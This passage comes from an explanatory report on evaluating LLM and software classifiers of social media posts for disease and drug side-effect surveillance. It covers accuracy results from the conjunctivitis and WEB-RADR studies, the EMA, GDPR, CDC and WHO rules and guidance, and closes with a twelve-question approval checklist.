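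The real posts included 370 from X, 290 from forums and 956 from YouTube. Most had no human labels, so the researchers compared the other models with GPT-4. On forum posts, Claude 3 Sonnet's outbreak probabilities correlated with GPT-4's at 0.93. The two models rated these posts similarly, but both could make the same mistakes.

A comparison of GPT-4 with two ophthalmologists on 90 posts is more informative. When asked what had caused the conjunctivitis, GPT-4 rarely named a cause that the doctors had ruled out (specificity 0.83 to 1.00), but it often missed causes they had identified (recall 0.32 to 0.71, depending on the cause and the doctor). Averaged over causes, recall was 0.63 on synthetic posts, 0.47 on forum posts and 0.10 on posts from X. The last figure is very rough because it comes from just 26 posts, but it suggests that the synthetic posts were too easy. The doctors may also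 have had little evidence for their judgments, since telling viral from bacterial conjunctivitis is difficult even in a clinic.

When a disease is rare, even a classifier with high specificity can leave staff with many irrelevant posts to read. For acute haemorrhagic conjunctivitis, a severe and very contagious form, GPT-4 had a specificity of 0.99 and a recall of 0.71 judged against one of the doctors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts describe this disease. GPT-4 would flag 71 of them and about 1,000 others, so staff would read about 15 posts for each true report. That much reading may be worthwhile for a dangerous outbreak, but the flags would be a poor basis for an automatic warning.

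Deiner and colleagues propose using LLMs as a first line of documentation that alerts health agencies to small, early outbreaks, with people following up the most severe. The proposal is reasonable, and current models may well miss less than the older ones they tested. But they did not follow up any posts to see whether an outbreak had occurred, so an agency would need a trial like New York's to find out.

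### Social media and drug side effects

The results for medicines are less encouraging. In WEB-RADR, a European project begun in 2014, regulators, drug companies and universities tested whether social media could reveal new side effects. Caster and colleagues published the project's largest test in 2018 as *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. Software extracted mentions of drugs and symptoms from millions of Twitter and Facebook posts, then searched for pairs that occurred together more often than expected.

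The researchers checked whether these statistics could distinguish 200 known safety problems from other pairs of drugs and symptoms. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a real problem ranks above a false one. The posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while VigiBase, WHO's database of official reports, scored between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, 16% of the known problems could be detected in the posts before experts had recognised them, compared with 33% in VigiBase.

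The project therefore advised against searching general social media for side effects across all drugs. Its later recommendations allowed for searches on narrower subjects, such as drug misuse and medicines taken during pregnancy, where official reports are scarce.

WEB-RADR used posts from 2012 to 2015 and software much weaker than today's LLMs, so a new test might give a better result. But even software that read posts more accurately would find little about a rare liver reaction, because people rarely post about one. They post often about drowsiness and weight gain, which doctors already know about. *Detecting adverse drug events in social media*, the review of 100 studies, still lists real-world deployment as a gap in 2026. It also found that only about 5% of the studies used posts in languages other than English and 12% had comprehensive labelling guidelines. High scores on test posts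 are therefore weak evidence that a system would protect patients, particularly those who don't write in English.

New York's restaurant reviews worked better partly because what they reported was easier to check. Diners at one table share a meal, an epidemiologist can call them, and an inspector can visit the kitchen. Someone who posts about a drug may be anonymous, take several medicines, and never reply when contacted.

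In Module VI of its guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices, the European Medicines Agency asks drug companies to screen the websites and social media pages they control for possible side effects, rather than the whole internet. If a company learns of a case elsewhere online, it should assess whether the case is reportable. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, and many posts lack at least one of these. The international guideline ICH E2D(R1), finalised in 2025, takes a similar approach to digital platforms.

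### What is required and what is only recommended

No official document sets a minimum precision or recall for classifying health posts, so the agency has to justify its own limits. Most of the binding rules concern personal data.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to posts that anyone can read, and it gives health information extra protection. It makes exceptions for public health work with a basis in law and for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but an agency using an exception must still meet the other rules, such as collecting no more data than it needs. Large-scale processing of health data normally requires a written risk assessment beforehand. The regulation also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI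 Act include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for health services, but not disease surveillance. A surveillance classifier could therefore fall under much stricter rules if an agency began using its output to help decide eligibility.

CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2001) lists nine qualities of a system for evaluators to describe: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value positive (precision), representativeness, timeliness and stability. Sensitivity covers both the share of cases that a system finds and its ability to detect outbreaks, which can differ greatly. For example, New York's Yelp system found only a small share of the city's food poisoning cases but still detected outbreaks. Epitweetr did well on timeliness but eventually did badly on stability. Under CDC's 2004 framework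 for systems that detect outbreaks early, evaluators should also weigh speed against missed outbreaks and false alarms, because improving one usually worsens another.

WHO's guidance is also not binding. Its *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) calls for human oversight, transparency, accountability and fair treatment of different groups. Its *Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Public Health Surveillance* (2017) advises agencies not to share identifiable surveillance data with bodies likely to use them against individuals. For example, a health department that collects posts about drug use should not give the police the names of the people who wrote them.

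Researchers recommend further steps that no regulator requires. Laurence and colleagues advise having experts label a validation set even when an LLM needs no training. Deiner and colleagues call for regular bias checks and clear rules on which alerts go to a person. These steps are sensible conditions for a contract with a supplier, because the law may not require them.

### A checklist before approval

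Whoever approves a system should have a written answer to each of these questions.

1. **Use:** What happens when the classifier flags a post? Reject any automatic action that could harm a person or business.
2. **Misses:** Which other system would catch a case or outbreak that this one misses, and how much later?
3. **Accuracy:** What are the precision and recall, with intervals, on recent posts from the same platform and in the same languages?
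4. **Search:** How many true reports does the keyword search leave out?
5. **Reading load:** How many posts will staff read in an ordinary week and in a week of heavy news coverage? Who will read them?
6. **Follow-up:** Can staff contact the author or check the report in another way?
7. **Benefit:** In a live trial, what did the system find that existing sources had missed, and how many hours did that take?
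8. **Published figures:** Has the team corrected the figure for classification errors and compared it with official data over several seasons?
9. **Groups:** Is recall lower for some languages, dialects, ages or regions? If the team can't measure this, which other source covers those groups?
10. **Privacy:** What is the legal basis for collecting the posts? Who can see them, does an outside company receive them, and when does the team delete them?
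11. **Dependence:** What will the agency do if the platform or the LLM provider withdraws access at a week's notice?
12. **Stopping:** Who can switch the system off, and what error rate would oblige them to do so?

A system that only gives staff background information can start before question 8 is answered. For alerts, questions 5 and 6 should be answered first, because New York's Twitter trial had problems with both.
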